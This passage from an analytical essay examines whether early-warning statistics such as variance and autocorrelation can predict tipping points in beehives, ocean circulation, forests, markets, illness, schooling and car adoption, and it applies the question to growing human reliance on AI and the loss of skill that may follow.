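The researchers also used mean temperature as an alarm. They chose the threshold that best separated the two groups in these same data and required the trend to exceed it for at least five days in a row. With readings every 20 minutes, the alarm went off in all ten hives, only four of which collapsed. With daily averages, it went off in eight hives, only two of which collapsed. Some alarms came several weeks before the hive's temperature pattern changed, but this also happened in healthy hives.

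Part of the problem was that hive temperature did not reliably track colony strength. In several hives the temperature stayed steady while the number of bees fell, and in others it dropped while the colony held its strength or grew. Slow waves also dominated the fluctuations from the start, so they could not shift much further toward low frequencies (spectral reddening). In the 20-minute data, some abrupt changes in variance and autocorrelation coincided with people handling the sensors.

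Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still be useful to a beekeeper. That depends on how the beekeeper would respond. If the response is to treat for mites, and treatment is cheap, it makes more sense to treat every hive in August than to wait for an alarm that goes off in all of them.

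## The record in climate

Proverbio and colleagues could check their alarms against hives that had collapsed, but climate scientists have no recent collapse on which to test a warning, because nobody has measured a major ocean current shutting down. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, calls this a "zero-shot" prediction problem, which needs a very strong theory because researchers can't easily validate the method on earlier events. Anyone monitoring reliance on AI would also start without earlier events to test against.

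### Abrupt shifts in the distant past

Seabed mud and polar ice preserve traces of older collapses. In 2008, Dakos and colleagues examined eight abrupt shifts in ancient climate and found that autocorrelation had risen before every one. The oldest was the end of "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago, when a tropical climate gave way to an icy one. In *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, Thompson and Sieber (2010) thought that the sediment record gave an excellent prediction of that shift.

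All eight records rose, which would happen by luck only once in 256 times if each had an even chance of rising and the records were independent. But the researchers started from known shifts, which exposes the result to the prosecutor's fallacy. If that selection raised the chance of a spurious rise to 70 percent per record, all eight would rise about 6 percent of the time.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen replied in 2010 with a detailed ice-core record of the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, a series of abrupt warmings during the last ice age. An approaching fold should raise both variance and autocorrelation, but they found no such rise. They concluded that random shocks probably caused the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

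Later researchers did find warnings before these events, but only in fluctuations that lasted decades, according to Boers (2021) in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*. Faster fluctuations may have hidden a real signal. But each extra frequency band researchers search gives them another chance of finding a rise by luck.

Flickering also appears in the ancient record. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* (2024) describes two shifts from a wet to a dry climate in Africa, one about 6,000 years ago and one about 379,000 years ago. Extreme episodes lasting 20 to 80 years began more than a thousand years before each shift. Somebody living through the first few episodes could not have known whether the shift was 100 years away or 1,000.

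### A stand-in for the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. It also carries salt north, which makes the water there dense enough to sink and so keeps the circulation going. If rain or melting ice dilutes that water, the flow weakens, less salt arrives, and the flow weakens further. In many models this feedback creates two stable states, one with strong circulation and the other with weak circulation.

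Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. For earlier decades they use a "fingerprint", a quantity with a longer record that should rise and fall with the flow. The most common one is the sea surface temperature south of Greenland, which should drop, relative to the rest of the world, when less warm water arrives. Researchers remove the seasonal cycle and then subtract some multiple of global warming:

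fingerprint = temperature anomaly south of Greenland − k × global temperature anomaly.

Boers computed the indicators for eight such indices, four based on temperature since 1870 and four on salinity since 1900. Almost all showed significant increases in variance and autocorrelation. He also estimated the return rate, which fell from close to 1 to close to 0 over the last century. He concluded that the circulation might have lost almost all its stability.

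#### Adjusting for changing shocks

Stormier or longer-lasting weather could be mistaken for slower recovery, so Boers compared how far an index was from its normal level with how much it then changed. If an index that is 1 degree too cold typically regains 0.3 degrees in the next year, its return rate is roughly 0.3 per year. Stronger weather shocks scatter the points around this relationship but don't change its slope. Longer-lasting shocks do distort the slope, so Boers used a form of regression that also estimates how persistent the shocks are.

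Any method for separating slow recovery from slowly fading shocks has a limit. When shocks fade gradually, swapping the system's recovery rate with the rate at which the shocks fade leaves the autocorrelation unchanged, however far apart the measurements are. A system that recovers at a rate of 1 under shocks that fade at 0.5 therefore has the same autocorrelation as one that recovers at 0.5 under shocks that fade at 1. Researchers need outside knowledge to tell the two apart. For the ocean, they can reasonably assume that weather changes faster than currents, but in a hospital, a staff shortage could easily outlast the department's recovery from a single bad week.

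#### Gaps in the old data

In *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Chen and Tung (2023) traced the apparent slowing to how oceanographers had collected the data. Before the 1950s, only a few percent of the boxes on the salinity map contained a measurement in a given month. The dataset fills an empty box with the usual value for the season, which doesn't vary from year to year.

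Suppose that salinity rises and falls together across a whole region, and that boxes without measurements are counted as unchanged. The calculated regional average then moves only 5 percent as far as the true average when 5 percent of the boxes have measurements, and half as far when 50 percent do. This increase in coverage raises the variance of the calculated average a hundredfold, although the ocean is no more variable than before. A hospital that counts unreported errors as zero would record a similar false rise in variance when its staff began to report more of them.

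Chen and Tung tested the explanation on two climate models whose complete salinity data contained no warning. When they kept only the model data from places and times with real observations, a warning appeared. They also argued that two of Boers's salinity indices had the wrong sign, so that their supposed decline was really an increase. The sign doesn't affect variance, but it does affect whether the indices suggest a weakening current.

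Boers's own comparison with climate models raises a separate doubt about the fingerprint. The return rate fell significantly for the simulated circulation in six of 15 models and for the simulated temperature fingerprint in three, but no model showed both. Boers suspects that the models are too stable. With so few models, the lack of overlap could be chance, but it does not support the idea that slower recovery in the fingerprint reveals slower recovery in the current. Even a perfect record of the current's strength might not be enough, since Lohmann notes that in several models the strength gives no warning before the current collapses.

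### From slowing to a date

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the circulation would collapse. Near a fold, the square of the return rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the fold. If conditions worsen steadily, the squared return rate therefore falls linearly over time, and the system reaches the fold when it hits zero.

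They used the temperature fingerprint from 1870 to 2020, with k = 2 because the far north warms faster than the globe. In the best fit, the decline starts in 1924 and takes 133 years, which puts the tipping point in 2057. They also fitted the whole fold equation, including random shocks, directly to the data. The current estimate from this second method is 2065, with a 95 percent interval from 2037 to 2109.

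The estimated dates of collapse have changed several times. The April 2023 preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave an interval of 2034 to 2128. The version published in July gave 2025 to 2095, and the University of Copenhagen (2023) announced a collapse in that period "with 95 percent certainty". *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, August 2025) reported a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years.

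An error of eight years is small compared with the effect of the choice of k.

| Multiple of global warming subtracted (k) | Estimated collapse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

With k = 1, which earlier researchers had used, the estimate falls outside the interval for k = 2. This can happen because each interval accounts for the uncertainty from having only one record but assumes that the fingerprint and the model are right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen got each interval by simulating 1,000 records from their fitted model and estimating the date again from each. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would increase the uncertainty. They defend k = 2 on the grounds that it best matches a separate estimate of the current's strength between 1957 and 2004.

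In their model, with 50 years of data in each window, variance is also useful as a warning for only about 40 years. A rise in variance becomes detectable 59 years before the fold, when about 44 percent of the distance to it is left. By 20 years before the fold, when about 15 percent is left, a random shock is likely to tip the system before another 50 years of data could be collected.

A second team got a similar date from different data. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used a reconstruction of the ocean at the southern edge of the Atlantic and estimated a collapse date of 2050, with an 80 percent range of 2037 to 2064. The team warned that the agreement might be a coincidence.

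#### Dating a collapse that cannot happen

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the dating methods on 10,000 simulated records from a system with one stable state and no tipping point, so the methods should have predicted no tipping in any of them. The simulations included a trend and shocks that became more persistent over time.

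The model-fitting method of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave a tipping date every time. Extrapolating from autocorrelation gave one in about three quarters of the records, and extrapolating from Boers's adjusted return rate gave one in about half. The estimated return rate only fluctuated around a constant value, but any slight downward trend reaches zero if extended far enough. An ordinary significance test would have correctly shown no change. In this test, the adjusted rate was good at detecting change and failed only when the researchers used it to predict a date.

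Ben-Yami and colleagues then simulated systems that were approaching a fold. The model-fitting method worked well when all its assumptions held, but it predicted tipping too early when shocks became more persistent over time, and too late when measurement errors shrank, as they have in ocean data. The methods also assume that whatever is driving the system towards the fold will keep changing at the same rate. For the main driver of warming, the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, this would happen only in an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil-fuel use.

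Boers is one of the critics, although his 2021 paper supplied much of the evidence for slowing. He and his co-authors still think the statistics can show which parts of the climate have become less stable, but they object to using them to predict when a collapse will happen. Their objection seems decisive, because a method that gives a collapse date for a system that can't collapse shouldn't be used to set deadlines.

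### Conflicting results from newer models

Simulations give conflicting results on whether the indicators would work even with perfect data. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years' warning in a complex climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Direct measurements of the real current will not cover that long a period until around 2554.

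*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) reports a harder test. It compared 50,000 simulated runs in which the Atlantic circulation collapsed with runs under the same scenario in which it did not. Two hundred years before the collapse, the standard indicators could not distinguish the two groups. The indicators are best suited to a slow approach to a fold. The test didn't isolate that case, because shocks and the speed of change also helped cause the collapses, and it can't be isolated in the real Atlantic either.

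van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the standard indicators depended on which stretch of time before a simulated collapse they analysed. They proposed watching the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, because it is directly involved in the salt feedback. By that measure, they concluded, the circulation is heading towards tipping. Unlike the standard indicators, this one depends on understanding the mechanism.

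Researchers also disagree about the observations. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning of an approaching tipping point, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the current has weakened.

Two studies from the second half of 2026 disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) has the kind of tipping point that early warning indicators can detect. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by 0.5 parts per million a year, and the circulation survived 5.5°C of warming. When they raised it faster, the circulation collapsed at about 2°C. The collapse was rate-induced, so there is no fixed temperature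 at which the circulation collapses. If reliance on AI behaved like this, a department might safely reach a level of AI use over ten years that would ruin it if it got there in two.

*Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no tipping in the other model. The circulation weakened roughly in proportion to warming, became weak enough to count as collapsed by the usual threshold, and recovered promptly when the planet cooled. Someone watching only the strength of the current might have mistaken this for a tipping point.

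Even if there is a fold, the warning may come after the system has passed it. Lohmann simulated 10,000 copies of a simple system as changing conditions pushed it past a fold fairly quickly. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply just before the system collapsed, but the old stable state had disappeared some time earlier. The rise was much smaller in a single record, from which an analyst would first have to remove the trend.

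Lohmann also describes a "catch-22". Even if researchers show that a signal in real data comes from critical slowing down, they still don't know whether a large shift or a minor one will follow, because parts of the circulation might collapse separately. To find out, they need a detailed model, which the indicators were supposed to make unnecessary. He would accept a warning as evidence if theory, realistic models and observations all supported it.

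### The sea-ice false alarm

Arctic sea ice once looked like a good candidate for tipping, because dark water absorbs more sunlight than ice, and the extra heat melts more ice. In *False alarms* (2015), Wagner and Eisenman studied a simplified climate model in which the ice disappears smoothly, with no fold and no acceleration. As the planet warmed in the model, the autocorrelation of summer ice area still rose, while its variance fell.

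Thermal inertia can produce this combination. Suppose that a temperature disturbance T follows

C × dT/dt = −bT + random shocks,

where b is the strength of the restoring feedback and C is the heat capacity, the amount of heat it takes to warm the system by one degree. The return rate is b/C, and the variance is proportional to 1/(bC). If open water replaces ice and C doubles, recovery takes twice as long and variance halves. The slowing is real, but the restoring feedback is as strong as ever and no threshold is any closer.

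Checking whether variance also rises would catch this false alarm, but Wagner and Eisenman showed that a similar mechanism can raise both indicators without a bifurcation. A radiology department's correction of mistakes might slow down in the same harmless way if its managers switched from weekly to monthly error reviews, even if each review was as effective as before.

### The Amazon from space

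A forest, unlike a single ocean current, offers thousands of places to measure. In 2022 Boulton, Lenton and Boers used satellite records of the Amazon's vegetation to compute autocorrelation place by place. They reported that more than three quarters of the rainforest had lost resilience since the early 2000s. The loss was faster in drier areas and closer to human activity.

This pattern is better evidence than the overall rise, because a forest should weaken first in dry and disturbed areas. But Ben-Yami and colleagues note that researchers can't easily tell which of several satellite measures of vegetation is right for judging the forest's stability.

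Satellites also wear out, and their replacements are usually better. A long vegetation record typically combines data from several instruments, at times with more than one in orbit. Technicians adjust the instruments so that their averages match, which is enough for studying trends in the amount of vegetation but doesn't remove the differences in their random errors.

Smaller errors raise the measured autocorrelation even if the forest stays the same. Suppose the forest's true autocorrelation is 0.6 and each satellite's errors have as much variance as the forest. When analysts average measurements from three overlapping satellites instead of using one, the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.3 to 0.45.

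Averaging over thousands of locations makes this problem worse. With five years of monthly data, chance alone moves the estimate for one location by about 0.12, so an artificial rise of 0.15 would be hard to detect. Across 400 independent locations, the chance errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.006 in the average. The artificial rise doesn't cancel, because every location shares the same satellites, so it is more than 20 times the remaining chance error. Taylor Smith and colleagues found this effect in simulated and real satellite data in *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series* (2023). The bias was typically more pronounced in regional averages than in single locations.

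Comparing autocorrelation with variance can reveal the problem, as it can with sea ice. The geographical pattern in the Amazon is also hard to explain by the satellites alone, but it's possible, because their errors may be larger relative to the signal over some kinds of forest than others. A hospital group that gave every department a better skills test in the same year would have the same problem, and adding more departments wouldn't help.

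### Which indicators suit which system

Clarke and colleagues compared how long parts of the climate take to respond with the time over which people are changing the conditions, which they took to be 50 years. They describe the estimates as crude.

| System | Response time (years) | Response time ÷ 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 15–300 | 0.3–6 |
| Amazon rainforest | 50–200 | 1–4 |
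| Greenland ice sheet | 1,000–15,000 | 20–300 |

None of these systems meets the one-tenth limit for indicators computed over time. Indicators computed from snapshots of weakly linked places keep some skill up to a ratio of about 1. They may suit a forest, although the Amazon is at the edge of that range or beyond it. Clarke and colleagues expect snapshots to do poorly for an ocean circulation because it moves largely as a whole.

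By contrast, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's fit for the Atlantic implies a starting return rate of about 3 per year, so disturbances in the temperature fingerprint fade in about four months. That is easily fast enough for the indicators to work over a decline of 133 years. But four months is a plausible recovery time for the sea surface and a very short one for a current that spans an ocean. If the fluctuations in the fingerprint come mostly from the surface, their slowing may reveal little about the circulation below.

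Clarke and colleagues kept the strength and character of the shocks constant, so the limits they found don't cover changing noise. Lohmann's review of that problem found that critical slowing down mostly still occurs under unusual kinds of noise, but that the standard indicators often give more false alarms and miss more transitions. Boers's adjusted return rate is the better choice when shocks are becoming more persistent, but it doesn't correct for gaps in the data or a fingerprint that tracks the wrong thing.

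Snapshots might work for hospital departments if each department changed mostly independently of the others. But if they all use the same vendor's software, one faulty update disturbs them all at once, and 400 departments may then provide little more information than one.

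## The record in markets, illness, epidemics and schooling

Markets, illness, epidemics and schooling are the closest cases to reliance on AI because they involve people, who, unlike ocean currents, can react to forecasts, anticipate change, copy one another and rewrite the rules. Researchers have tried the indicators on such cases fairly often. Of the empirical studies that Dakos and colleagues reviewed, 22.6 percent were in health, a larger share than in climate, and 12 percent were in the social sciences.

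### Stock market crashes

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined three American and two European stock indices before major crashes of the past century. Variance rose strongly before the crashes, but the markets did not show the slower recovery that theory predicts.

Guttal and colleagues concluded that the shocks had probably become stronger and that the crashes were noise-induced. They still proposed rising variability as a warning sign, but cautioned that it may give false alarms.

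Traders may also erase the slowing, because they can profit from a slow, predictable recovery. If an index 10 percent below its usual level reliably regained a tenth of the gap each day, anyone who noticed could buy today and expect to gain about 1 percent by tomorrow. Enough buyers would close the gap at once.

Later tests have produced conflicting results. Global Tipping Points (2023) reports that attempts to detect signals before economic shocks have had "varying levels of success". Tan and Cheong (2014) reported strong signals in American housing data, including building permits and home sales, before the subprime crisis. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2019) found evidence of slowing before the stock market crash of October 1987, but mixed results for the crises of 1997, 2000 and 2008. Slowing may have been easier to find in housing because houses are slow and expensive to trade, so buyers can't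 close a price gap within a day. But all of these researchers started from known crises, so the prosecutor's fallacy applies to their work too.

### Depression and seizures

Low mood can lead people to withdraw from friends and activities, which lowers their mood further. This loop might create two stable states, one healthy and one depressed.

*Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression* (van de Leemput, Wichers and colleagues, 2014) provided the first evidence from a large group. It used records from 535 people in the general population and 93 depressed patients, who rated emotions such as cheerfulness and sadness several times a day for less than a week. Emotions lingered longer and varied more in people whose symptoms later shifted into or out of depression.

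But the comparison was between people, and a few days of ratings cannot show a rise within one person. Some people may always have lingering moods and a higher risk of depression.

Wichers and Groot (2016), in *Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression*, followed one man for 239 days while he gradually came off antidepressants. He rated his mood up to ten times a day. He relapsed during the study, and the autocorrelation and variance of his ratings rose beforehand, as the theory predicts. But a study of one patient and one relapse can't show how often the same rise occurs in people who stay well, and the change in medication might have affected his moods directly.

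Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022) addressed false alarms in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder using early warning signals*. Twenty patients answered five questionnaires a day for four months, and eleven had one or two transitions. When autocorrelation rose, the chance of a coming transition went from about a third to a little under a half. A rise in standard deviation was less informative, and a patient with no signal could still have a transition. A psychiatrist might phone a patient because of such an alarm, but would be unlikely to change the medication.

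Far more data are available for epilepsy. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analysed long recordings of electrical brain activity from 28 people. They compared the recordings' variance and autocorrelation with those of specially designed surrogate data and found no evidence of slowing before 105 seizures. A shortage of measurements can't easily explain that result. Seizures may be a different kind of transition, but researchers had repeatedly proposed them as a case where the indicators should work.

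### Epidemics

An infection can cause a sustained outbreak once its effective reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case leads to, exceeds 1. In standard models, a transcritical bifurcation occurs when this number crosses 1, so case counts should take longer to settle after a small disturbance as the number approaches 1.

*Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (Arnold and Ferrari, 2025) simulated measles in a population of 500,000. In 100 runs, the vaccination rate at birth dropped from at least 93 percent to between 60 and 80 percent, and unprotected people accumulated until the reproduction number reached 1. In 100 matching runs, vaccination stayed high. The study computed eight indicators from monthly counts of positive tests.

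Even with a perfect test, the best accuracy was 0.72. Accuracy here is the average of the share of approaching epidemics that set off an alarm and the share of quiet runs that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Variance and the mean number of cases both reached 0.72, while autocorrelation reached only 0.62, so no indicator did better than counting cases. Arnold and Ferrari chose the alarm settings that worked best on these same runs, so a health agency would probably do somewhat worse.

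The researchers then added other illnesses that cause a similar rash, and a test that was right for 90 percent of people with measles and 90 percent of people without it. The table shows how well three indicators separated the two sets of runs when the other illnesses were, on average, seven times as common as measles.

| Indicator | AUC, perfect test | AUC, 90% test, other illnesses steady | AUC, 90% test, other illnesses in outbreaks |
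|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.70 | 0.68 | within 0.04 of guessing |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.70 | within 0.05 of guessing |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.62 | 0.66 | within 0.01 of guessing |

For every measles case, this test gives 0.9 correct positives and 0.7 false ones, so about 44 percent of the positives are false. A steady stream of false positives hardly affects the trend, but rubella outbreaks add slow waves of them that hide the change in measles. A radiology department that counts reporting errors could have the same problem if each software release brought its own wave of mistakes.

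During a real epidemic, governments also change the conditions. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, found that the indicators generally fell before the second wave in European countries, when they should have risen. Conditions changed again before the first wave had finished dying down, and its long decline dominated the statistics. Similarly, if a hospital changes its AI policy every few months, reliance on AI there may never be stable enough to provide a baseline for measuring change.

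### Students who stop practising

*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues, 2026) applied the indicators to data from bettermarks, a mathematics platform that schools use in Germany and the Netherlands. The data covered 1.67 million practice attempts by 9,401 students who dropped out, which here means stopping before they completed their practice, not leaving school.

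The researchers compared each student's score on each problem with the average for that problem, then computed six indicators over an expanding window that started with 50 problems. They flagged a student if any indicator moved more than two standard deviations from its running average, in the direction of a warning, at least twice in a row.

By this rule, 88.2 percent of the students showed a signal. The first one came, on average, 47 percent of the way through a student's record. The average student solved 178 problems at roughly 33 a month, so a teacher would have nearly three months to act before the student stopped.

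However, the rule gave each student several chances to be flagged by coincidence. Each indicator flagged between 35 and 52 percent of the students. Only five of the six indicators were distinct, because the return rate is the inverse of autocorrelation. If those five had flagged students independently, 95 percent of students would have had at least one flag.

The sample also contained no students who kept practising, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the 88.2 percent. The rule might flag 30 percent of persistent students, or as many as 88 percent.

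Saqr and colleagues interpret the timing of the warnings as a sign of critical slowing down, because few came early. But the window needed 50 problems, or 28 percent of an average record, before it could produce any warning. The last column of the table shows where warnings would fall in an average record if they were spread evenly over the remaining 72 percent.

| Part of the record | Warnings observed | Warnings if spread evenly after problem 50 |
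|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1% | 0% |
| Second quarter | 22.2% | 30% |
| Third quarter | 39.7% | 35% |
| Fourth quarter | 37.9% | 35% |

Warnings still tend to come late, but this tendency is much weaker than it appears from the raw percentages. They also became slightly less common in the final quarter, when they should be most common if a fold is approaching.

#### Counting false positives as successes

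About 14.5 percent of the students had warning signals only in the first half of their records. Saqr and colleagues treated these signals as possible false positives and said the students had not dropped out afterwards, although they had described the whole sample as dropouts. They then compared the students' average scores before and after the warning. The average changed by at least a quarter in 77.8 percent of the 1,021 cases analysed, and they concluded that most of the supposed false positives had preceded real changes in performance. Scores rose in 58.9 percent of the cases and fell in the rest.

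The size of these changes is misleading because relative scores are centred on zero. A rise in a student's average from 0.02 to 0.05 counts as a 150 percent improvement, though the scale runs from about −1 to 1. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.30, so even if a student's true average stays at 0.05, the averages from two sets of 89 problems will differ by a quarter or more about 78 percent of the time by chance alone.

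Significance tests are less sensitive to this problem, and 29.2 percent of the changes were significant at the 5 percent level, well above the 5 percent expected from chance. Some students probably did change. But students' relative scores may shift as school mathematics moves from topic to topic, without any tipping point. The researchers did not report how often scores changed in students who had no early warning.

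The reinterpretation has some basis in theory, since an indicator can show that a state is weakening without showing what will replace it. But applying it after the fact makes the claim very hard to refute, because a warning counts as correct whether the flagged student stops practising or carries on and does better or worse. Saqr and colleagues suggest that students who stopped without a warning may have faced a sudden event, such as moving house, that left no time for one. Only a flagged student who carried on with hardly any change in scores would count against the indicators.

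Researchers could make the claim testable by stating in advance which change a warning predicts, how large it must be and how soon it must come, and then checking how often the same change happens without a warning. A study of AI in hospitals would need to do the same, because over two years almost any department will change its staff, its software or its error rate, and any of these changes could be mistaken for the predicted shift.

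### Electric cars in Britain

The British market for second-hand electric cars is perhaps the closest published case to AI adoption, because the indicators were meant to give early notice of a welcome change of technology. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) used data from Auto Trader, the country's largest online car marketplace, to track electric cars' daily share of advert views from the start of 2018 to July 2023.

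Interest jumped five times. The first two jumps followed government announcements in February and November 2020 that sales of new petrol cars would be banned in future. The other three coincided with a fuel shortage in September 2021 and price spikes in March and June 2022. The researchers measured how long interest took to fall 75 percent of the way back to its earlier level. That time grew more than sixfold between the second jump and the fifth. They interpreted this as a loss of resilience in the petrol-dominated market.

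If the square-root law for a fold held, a sixfold increase in return time would mean that by June 2022 the market was only about 3 percent as far from the tipping point as it had been in November 2020.

A different explanation is that the later shocks lasted longer. A government announcement takes one day, but petrol can stay expensive for weeks, and people may keep looking at electric cars that whole time. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each return relative to its own jump controls for differences between the events, but this only accounts for the size of each shock, not its duration.

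Autocorrelation and variance also rose significantly when measured in two-year windows. The earliest windows contain none of the five jumps and the last contains three, and that difference alone could raise both statistics. Variance could also have risen simply because the share did, as with algae in a lake. However, the researchers found increases across a range of window lengths and degrees of smoothing, including some that removed the jumps more fully.

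Lennart Baumgärtner, a referee in the published discussion, doubted the significance test. Boulton and colleagues had shuffled the data 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled records produced an equally strong trend. Shuffling removes the correlation between one day and the next, and they replied that this was its purpose. But people's interest in cars presumably carries over from day to day even in a stable market. A fairer comparison would hold that correlation constant, as the surrogate series in the 2012 guide to the indicators did.

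When the researchers split the adverts by price, most of the signals lost significance. Views of cars costing between £10,000 and £20,000 seemed to take off from December 2022, and the researchers suggested that these parts of the market might already have tipped. They also gave a more ordinary explanation, that many people had leased new electric cars for three years in 2020 and prices fell when those cars came up for resale in 2023.

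#### Whether the market had a tipping point

Baumgärtner also asked what a tipping point would mean for a technology that spreads along an S-shaped curve. Boulton and colleagues answered that it is a critical mass, at which one more buyer eventually leads most of the rest to follow. The second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, described how two stable states could arise. Manufacturers invest in electric cars if they expect people to buy them, and people buy them if they expect manufacturers to invest, so the market could settle with both groups committed to electric cars or with neither. He added that a market might instead have any number of equilibria, one for every share of electric cars. He thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to use a few episodes of slowing in advert views to forecast a switch.

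Sales have grown since then, but the second-hand market has not switched to electric cars. They made up 2.5 percent of used sales in 2024 and 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Transport and Energy. Allan (2026), in *EVs lead the charge as used car market grows*, puts their share at around 5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Annual growth in the number sold slowed from 45.7 percent in 2025 to 23.2 percent in that quarter. In the simplest S-curve, percentage growth would hardly slow at such a low share. The supply of ex-lease cars may partly explain the slowdown, since the electric share of new sales had levelled off in 2023.

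New cars are further along, with electric models making up 34 percent of registrations in November 2026, according to New AutoMotive's *ZEV Mandate Drives BEV Registrations to Record Highs* (2026). But the government sets manufacturers targets for electric sales, so the figure doesn't show that the shift to electric cars has become self-sustaining.

A better test is whether sales hold up when support ends. newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026) describes a follow-up study, with Lenton among its lead authors, that found similar signals in European and Chinese sales data from just before the pandemic. The study places both markets past a tipping point, but had not claimed that the American market had tipped. The United States withdrew its federal purchase incentives in 2025, and newmobility.news reports that US electric vehicle sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 28 percent lower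 than a year earlier. If Europe or China withdrew its support and sales held up, that would be much stronger evidence of a second stable state than a rise in autocorrelation.

### Short records and people who react

Some of these records contain many measurements but few independent periods to compare. The Auto Trader data cover about 2,000 days, enough for fewer than three non-overlapping two-year windows. An average student's record contains fewer than four separate sets of 50 problems. With so few periods, a steady rise in an indicator may only reflect one bad year after two good ones.

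It is also unclear which quantity should slow down. Saqr and colleagues wanted to predict whether students would stop practising, but they analysed the students' scores, and a student with excellent marks can still stop. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that viewing an advert takes little effort, while buying a car is a rare commitment. People might lose interest in petrol cars long before they can afford to replace one. The choice is at least as hard for reliance on AI, because delegation, deference and unaided skill can change independently.

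Reflexive behaviour, meaning people's reactions to expectations and warnings, causes a more basic problem. Grimalda pointed out that expectations can push a social system and can change instantly. He wrote that if every government banned fossil fuels from tomorrow, the car market would tip overnight. Similarly, a hospital's managers might stop training radiologists to write reports unaided because they expect next year's software to make the skill unnecessary. The department would then be moving towards dependence before the software had changed, and perhaps too quickly for any indicator to detect.

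A warning can change the outcome it predicts. Saqr and colleagues note that students who see a warning may alter their behaviour, hiding the signal or creating a new one. If a school flags 100 students, 50 of whom would have stopped practising, and teachers persuade 30 of those 50 to continue, only 20 will stop. The indicator will then appear to be right 20 percent of the time instead of 50. A warning can also cause what it predicts, as when depositors hear that a bank is in danger and withdraw their money.

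Researchers can distinguish an indicator's accuracy from people's response to it by computing the indicator for everyone but showing it only to some. A hospital group could monitor all its departments, choose half at random to receive the alarms, and compare what followed alarms in each half. It would first have to decide how serious an alarm must be before withholding it would be wrong.

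## Whether reliance on AI has a tipping point

The argument for monitoring reliance on AI assumes that reliance has alternative stable states. The usual reason is a feedback loop in which delegation reduces practice, less practice lowers skill, and lower skill encourages more delegation. The three-wave study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found part of this pattern. Participants' use of AI rose while their confidence in solving difficult problems unaided fell from 90.0 to 72.7 percent, although confidence can fall without any loss of skill.

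The case that reliance on AI has a tipping point therefore rests mainly on mathematical models. Five models from 2026 contain a threshold, but in each one the threshold disappears when a particular assumption is dropped.

### Delegation that responds to performance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces a long series of similar tasks. Let H be the learner's unaided skill, D the share of tasks delegated to AI, and K the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1. Then

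dH/dt = H(1 − H) × [(1 − D)(1 − H) − βDH]

dD/dt = γD(1 − D) × [(1 − H)² − (1 − K)²].

In the first equation, the learner improves by doing tasks alone and forgets by delegating them, and β sets the strength of forgetting. In the second, delegation grows when the AI's expected error, (1 − K)², is smaller than the learner's, (1 − H)², and γ sets how fast it grows.

If the share of tasks delegated, D, stays fixed, skill settles at (1 − D)/(1 − D + βD), whatever its starting level. When β is 2, that level is 0.54 if the learner delegates 30 percent of tasks, 0.33 at 50 percent, and 0.05 at 90 percent. The loss can be severe, but each level of delegation has only one stable state, and reducing delegation brings the skill back.

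When D responds to performance, there are two stable states. In one, the learner has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the learner has no skill and delegates everything. Which one the learner reaches depends on where they start. A learner who is exactly as good as the AI ends up independent only if they begin by delegating less than

(1 − K)/(1 − K + βK).

With β at 2, that limit is 33 percent of tasks when K is 0.5, 11 percent when K is 0.8, and 5 percent when K is 0.9. The boundary between the two outcomes moves as AI improves, so a learner heading toward independence can end up heading toward dependence without changing their habits.

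The independent state remains stable until the AI is perfect, so this isn't a fold bifurcation. An expert who has stopped delegating stays an expert unless something disturbs them. The danger is mostly to people who are still learning, which fits the concern about "never-skilling" in medical education better than the concern that experts will lose their skills.

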